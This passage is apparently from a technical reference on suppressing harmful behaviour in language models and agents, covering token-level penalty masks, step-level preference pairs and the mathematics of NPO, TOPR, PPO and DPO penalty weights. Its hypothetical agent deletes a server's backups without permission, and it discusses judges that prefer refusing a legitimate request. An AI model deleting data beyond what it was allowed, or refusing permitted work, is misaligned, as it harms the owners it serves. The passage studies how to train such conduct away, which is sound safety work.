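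The number of directions determines how much the method protects. With only 8 directions, it treated too many shared steps as errors. With 128 or more, the directions also covered many real errors, so those errors got little penalty and training became unstable.

The main obstacle for a safety developer is that ResRL needs good responses to the same prompt. In the server example, seven attempts that left the backups alone would protect steps 1 to 7. They might also protect part of step 8, because deleting an old log file looks much like deleting a backup.

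### Penalizing confident mistakes

*TTPO* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) chooses tokens by how surprising they are. It trains a model on problems without known answers. The model answers each problem 64 times, and the most common answer serves as the label. Training pulls the model towards responses that agree with the label and penalizes those that disagree.

For Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2026, the most common answer, which served as the label, was wrong for about 85% of problems. Even then, about 79% of the responses that disagreed with it were also wrong. The penalties therefore mostly fell on real mistakes, though the other 21% fell on correct responses. A penalty can tolerate a poor judge better than imitation can, because it only requires identifying a bad response, not a good one.

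Within each penalized response, TTPO scores every token:

s = −log p × (1 − H)

Here p is the token's probability and H is the model's entropy at that position, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An unlikely token at a position where the model was confident, with p = 0.02 and H = 0.1, scores 3.5. A token with the same probability at an uncertain position, with H = 0.9, scores 0.4. A likely token with p = 0.95 and H = 0.1 scores 0.05. The mask removes the penalty from the lower-scoring half of the tokens.

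In one geometry problem, the model described a side of a square as vertical although its own coordinates made it horizontal. The mask kept the penalty on that claim but removed it from the correct coordinates nearby. Removing the mask lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 46.5% to 45.4% on AIME 2026, from 31.6% to 29.5% on HMMT 2026, and from 54.7% to 50.0% on BRUMO 2025.

The mask doesn't penalize tokens at uncertain positions, where Yeo and colleagues found that unlikely tokens often let a model recover from a mistake. But it concentrates the penalty on unlikely tokens elsewhere, and gradient ascent distorts the other probabilities most when the penalized token is unlikely. TTPO trained for only 100 steps and multiplied the penalties by 0.1, so this result doesn't show that the mask would be safe over many passes through a fixed file.

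The mask would also be a poor detector of harm. If an agent habitually deletes backups, the tokens of that command are likely and score low on surprise, so the mask would not penalize them. Because the mask always selects half the tokens, it would penalize about 200 of the 400 in the server example, at least 180 of them harmless. Surprise can help locate a reasoning error, but a developer needs other information to find a harmful decision.

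### Agents trained on unsafe actions

*RUBAS* (2026) is one of the few studies that train agents against unsafe actions and also measure how well they still complete their tasks. It scores complete trajectories separately on helpfulness and on the safety of the tools the agent uses, the arguments it passes to them and its final response. The paper reports consistently better safety across several benchmarks and models, with usefulness preserved. This is evidence for including helpfulness in the reward, but not for penalizing single steps, because the scores cover complete trajectories.

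*SafeBranch* (2026) argues for focusing on single steps because an agent's safety depends on its choices at a few points, while task completion depends on the whole trajectory. For example, a household robot might put a peach on a dirty plate and still reach its goal. The method looks for steps where the agent could finish the task after either a safe or an unsafe action.

If a preference pair starts at such a step, everything before it is part of the prompt, so training doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of the earlier steps. In the server example, the pair would begin after step 7 and contrast deleting the backups with asking the owner what else could be deleted. The two actions need to differ clearly, because training can lower the probability of both responses when they are similar.

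*COMPASS* (2026) builds such pairs for search agents. In trajectories that end in a harmful result, it finds the earliest step whose risk score exceeds a threshold. It also targets later risky steps and the final response, and mixes in ordinary tasks to limit loss of ability.

A developer can also reward a safe alternative directly. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent earns a reward for asking the user to approve a sensitive operation and then following the answer. This reward would suit step 8, where the owner could refuse and the agent could keep working.

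By contrast, *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses a judge that compares complete trajectories and can prefer refusing early over stopping late. That preference makes sense when the request itself is harmful, but the request to free up disk space was legitimate, and an early refusal would have left the job undone.

*AgentBoundary* (2026), a method for evaluating agents that use tools, would expose this failure because it reports completed tasks, unsafe actions and excessive refusals separately. It counts a forbidden action as unsafe even if the agent only proposes it.

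### The cost of judging each step

Someone or something has to decide which step was harmful, which is often less clear than in the server example. If the agent had misread the instructions in step 3, the harmful action would still be step 8, but the misreading would have led to it. Other trajectories have no single harmful step. An agent could look up a person's employer, daily route and home address in three searches, each of them ordinary, and assemble a profile that helps a stalker.

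Even an imperfect judge can greatly reduce the damage to useful skills. Suppose a developer has 1,000 trajectories like the one on the server, and a judge marks one step in each as harmful and is right 90% of the time. Training then penalizes harmless steps 100 times. A penalty on whole trajectories would do so 9,000 times, because each trajectory has nine harmless steps.

The effect of the judge's errors depends on whether they follow a pattern. If the 100 wrong choices are spread evenly over nine steps, each step gets about 11 penalties. If they all fall on step 10, because the deletion is easiest to notice in the agent's own report, the model is penalized 100 times for honestly reporting what it did.

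The judge also misses 100 deletions. If these resemble the ones it catches, training on the other 900 will probably reduce them too. But if they share a feature that the judge doesn't recognize, such as a command that deletes files without using the word "delete", the agent may keep deleting files that way. A method like TPO, which trains normally on everything outside the unwanted part, would make this worse by teaching the agent to imitate the missed deletions.

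Developers can measure these errors. *My FAULT* (2026) trains agents by penalizing only the steps cited in a verified diagnosis, and it tests which steps get penalized on 300 failed trajectories. For each trajectory, an independent language model marks the earliest step whose correction would most likely have turned the failure into a success. The test measures how far the most heavily penalized step is from the marked step. However, these are task failures rather than safety violations, and two language models can make the same mistakes.

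In a simulated environment, the developer can check more directly whether the blamed step caused the harm, by restarting the agent just before that step, substituting a different action and seeing whether the harm still occurs. This is seldom possible with logs from real use, because the server and its files have changed since the agent acted.

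## The penalties compared on one harmful response

After a developer chooses a response or step to penalize, the loss determines how strongly each update lowers its probability. Suppose a record contains one harmful response, generated by the model the developer is now training. The likelihood ratio r is the response's current probability divided by its original probability, so it starts at 1.

The table shows how the penalty weight, which multiplies the basic push against the response, changes with r when the response is treated as a single token with an advantage of −1. The weights and the comparisons below were derived for this reference from the published formulas and are not experimental results.

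| Penalty | r = 3 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| TOPR | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO, β = 1, preferred response unchanged | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| DPO, β = 1, preferred response changes by the same factor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

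At r = 3, the response has become more likely despite the penalty, perhaps because other training examples resemble it. PPO's penalty is then three times as strong as at the start, while TOPR's is no stronger. As r falls, PPO's penalty stops at r = 0.8, while the penalties from TOPR and NPO with β = 1 fade gradually. NPO with β = 0.1 still has 77% of its starting weight when the response is a hundred times less likely, so on a single token it behaves much like gradient ascent.

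### NPO with β = 1 is nearly a smooth TOPR

The ratio of NPO's weight at β = 1 to TOPR's is 2/(1 + r) when r is below 1 and 2r/(1 + r) when r is above 1. Both expressions lie between 1 and 2, so NPO penalizes the response at least as strongly as TOPR does, and at most twice as strongly. TOPR's weight has a corner at r = 1, where the cap takes effect, while NPO's changes smoothly.

The denominators can match too. NPO divides by the response's probability under the model before unlearning, and TOPR, the method from Le Roux and colleagues, divides by its probability under the model at the start of each training round. Both weights shrink in proportion to r once r is small, so the slow, logarithmic drift that Zhang and colleagues proved for NPO should also apply to TOPR's penalty in the same simple classifier.

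The mathematics experiments with TOPR are therefore some evidence about NPO with β = 1. They are weaker evidence about unlearning in practice, where β is often 0.1 and there are no correct solutions to train the model toward.

### How displacement escapes DPO's bound

DPO's weight and loss depend only on the margin between the preferred and the rejected response, so the loss's floor of zero doesn't limit how far either response can fall. A single pair is enough to show the problem, again with β = 1. Suppose the preferred response is a refusal, and the harmful response's gradient points in the same direction as the refusal's but is twice as long. Each small DPO step then lowers the harmful response's log-probability by twice as much as the refusal's, so the refusal's ratio r₁ is always the square root of the harmful response's ratio r₂:

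| Harmful response, r₂ | Refusal, r₁ | DPO weight | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the third row, the loss has fallen by 86%, which looks like success, but the refusal has lost 90% of its probability.

The last row of the first table, where the probabilities of both responses change by the same factor, is a limiting case. If the two responses had identical gradients, the pull and the penalty would cancel, and training on the pair would have no effect. Both probabilities could then fall only because of updates on other examples, and DPO's weight would stay at one half as they fell.

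### Why long trajectories turn a taper into a switch

The ratio of a trajectory is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% less likely, r is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. The same 1% change per token gives very different weights at different lengths:

| Tokens | TOPR | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.1 | Token's own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
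| 100 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.00009 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

At 1,000 tokens, TOPR acts almost like a switch. Its weight drops from 1 to 0.1 when each token becomes only 0.23% less likely.

Ordinary training can cause changes of this size. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, which introduced the smooth gate, measured token ratios in over 100,000 slightly off-policy responses. The ratios were tightly concentrated around 1, and the variance of their logarithms within a response was typically below 0.02. Ratios on samples from the older model should average 1, so at a variance of 0.02 their logarithms must average roughly −0.01. Over 1,000 tokens, that average again gives a ratio of about 0.00005 for the whole response.

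NPO's β partly corrects for length. If β is 1 divided by the number of tokens, r^β is the geometric mean of the per-token ratios. A β that works for short answers may therefore make the penalty fade much too early on an agent's longer trajectory.

#### Ratios for single tokens and whole responses

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO; Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes the geometric mean of the token ratios over the whole response, so that a few tokens can't make the ratio swing wildly. The exact correction for a token is the product of all ratios up to and including its own. This product tends to become extreme near the end of long responses, which often exceed 10,000 tokens, so *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* multiplies the token's own ratio by only the smallest ratio before it.

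Two invented trajectories show how these choices differ. In one, every token has become 1% less likely. In the other, the first token has become 10,000 times less likely and the rest are unchanged. The weights on the thousandth token, before any clipping, are:

| Ratio used | Every token 1% less likely | Only the first token changed |
|---|---|---|
| Token's own ratio | 0.99 | 1 |
| Geometric mean of the response | 0.99 | 0.99 |
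| Smallest earlier ratio times the token's own | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| Product up to the token | 0.00004 | 0.0001 |

In the second trajectory, the model has stopped producing the opening, so it will almost never reach the later text. Tian and colleagues traced collapses to penalties on such text. Only the smallest-ratio rule keeps the penalty in the first trajectory and removes it in the second.

GSPO's clipping would stop the penalty in both cases. Zheng and colleagues set its lower limit 0.0003 below 1, compared with 0.2 below 1 for GRPO. A 1,000-token response therefore loses its penalty once its total probability has fallen by about 26%, since 0.9997^1000 is about 0.74. The figure is 3% for 100 tokens and 95% for 10,000, so even with the geometric mean, how far the total probability can fall still depends on the response's length.

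This strict limit worked well on fresh responses. GSPO clipped roughly 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did, yet Zheng and colleagues found it trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model more efficiently. They conclude that GRPO's token-level updates are noisy. But *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the geometric mean no longer corrects exactly for off-policy data.

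When only one step of an agent's trajectory is harmful, a developer could compute the ratio over that step alone, given everything before it. If the step has 20 tokens and each becomes 1% less likely, the ratio is 0.82, however long the rest of the trajectory is.

### What to divide by when another model wrote the response

To correct for off-policy sampling, the denominator should be the probability that the original model gave the response in its original context. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) trained on solutions that a model had written with a hint in its prompt. Training was most stable with the hint in the denominator's context and without the usual clipping. For an agent's log, the context would include the system prompt and the tool descriptions.

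Recorded probabilities are also safer than the recomputed ones with which Qi and colleagues saw training collapse.

Even with the correct denominator, TOPR may barely penalize a long response from another model, because the ratio can be almost zero before training starts. The reference model is therefore a more practical denominator for suppressing recorded behaviour. Every ratio then starts at 1, so even a response that the model would never have written gets a full penalty at first. Before training, the developer can check each response's average probability per token under the reference model and leave out those with a very low average. If the record also includes good responses, their ratios should use the reference model too, because *ASymPO* finds that a shared denominator helps balance the good and bad responses.

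#### Doing without a denominator

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets the denominator to 1. The paper trains models on correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1, whose tokenizer can split the same text differently from the trained model's. Setting the denominator to 1 avoids this mismatch and allows the use of existing datasets without computing DeepSeek-R1's probabilities.

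Each token's weight is then its current probability. This was a drawback for learning from good solutions, because unlikely tokens had little effect on training, so Yan and colleagues added a function that gives them more weight. A penalty benefits from low weights on unlikely tokens, so the function would be counterproductive there. It raises the weight of a token with probability 0.01 from 0.01 to 0.08.

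They also dropped clipping for these solutions. With a denominator of 1, PPO's usual lower limit would block the penalty on every token whose probability is below 0.8.

Removing the denominator from a whole-response penalty is riskier. Fan and colleagues point out that deleting the reference model from NPO's weight turns the method back into gradient ascent. Their method, SimNPO, instead uses the response's average log-probability per token. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that models trained with SimNPO often drifted far from the original and lost much of their utility, even with a retain loss.

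Another option is to estimate the unknown model from its data, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes for the general case. For a language model, this could mean fine-tuning a copy on the log. But the copy might memorize the log and give every response in it such a high probability that the ratios start near zero.

### Where the removed probability goes

The penalty weight doesn't control which responses replace the penalized one. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with one harmful wording 50% of the time, a second harmful wording 30% of the time and a refusal 20% of the time. Each answer is a single token with its own logit, and the only training is a penalty on the first wording, applied in very small steps.

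Gradient ascent, NPO and TOPR then move the model through exactly the same sequence of distributions. Their weights multiply the whole update, so they change its size but not its direction. The last three columns show how much training each method needs to reach each point, measured as the sum of the step sizes:

| First wording's ratio | First harmful wording | Second harmful wording | Refusal | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 1 | TOPR |
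|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 37% | 23% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 70% | 25% | 2.5 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 0.05% | 95% | 5% | 5 | 270 | 540 |

When the first wording has become ten times less likely, the model's total rate of harmful answers has fallen only from 80% to 75%. Most of the removed probability has gone to the second wording, because a penalty raises the logit of the most likely alternative more than any other. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) also proves this.

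Further training makes the model worse than it was at the start. The refusal peaks at about 28% and then loses probability to the second wording. By the last row, 95% of the answers are harmful. Gradient ascent reaches this point quickly, while NPO with β = 1 and TOPR need so much more training that they might never reach it in practice. PPO stops at the second row, unless the developer collects new responses, which resets the ratios to 1.

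A weight can therefore limit how much the model changes, but it can't direct the probability to a better response. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push on very unlikely responses for a similar reason, after reproducing the squeezing effect in a simple classifier without a neural network. If the second wording had started at 10% and the refusal at 40%, the same penalty would have favoured the refusal.

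When the loss penalizes several responses, or includes a retain term or training on refusals, a fading weight does affect the direction of the update, because it shifts the balance between the terms. Razin and colleagues say it is generally difficult to describe which kinds of longer responses will gain probability, so a developer has to sample the trained model and read its responses.
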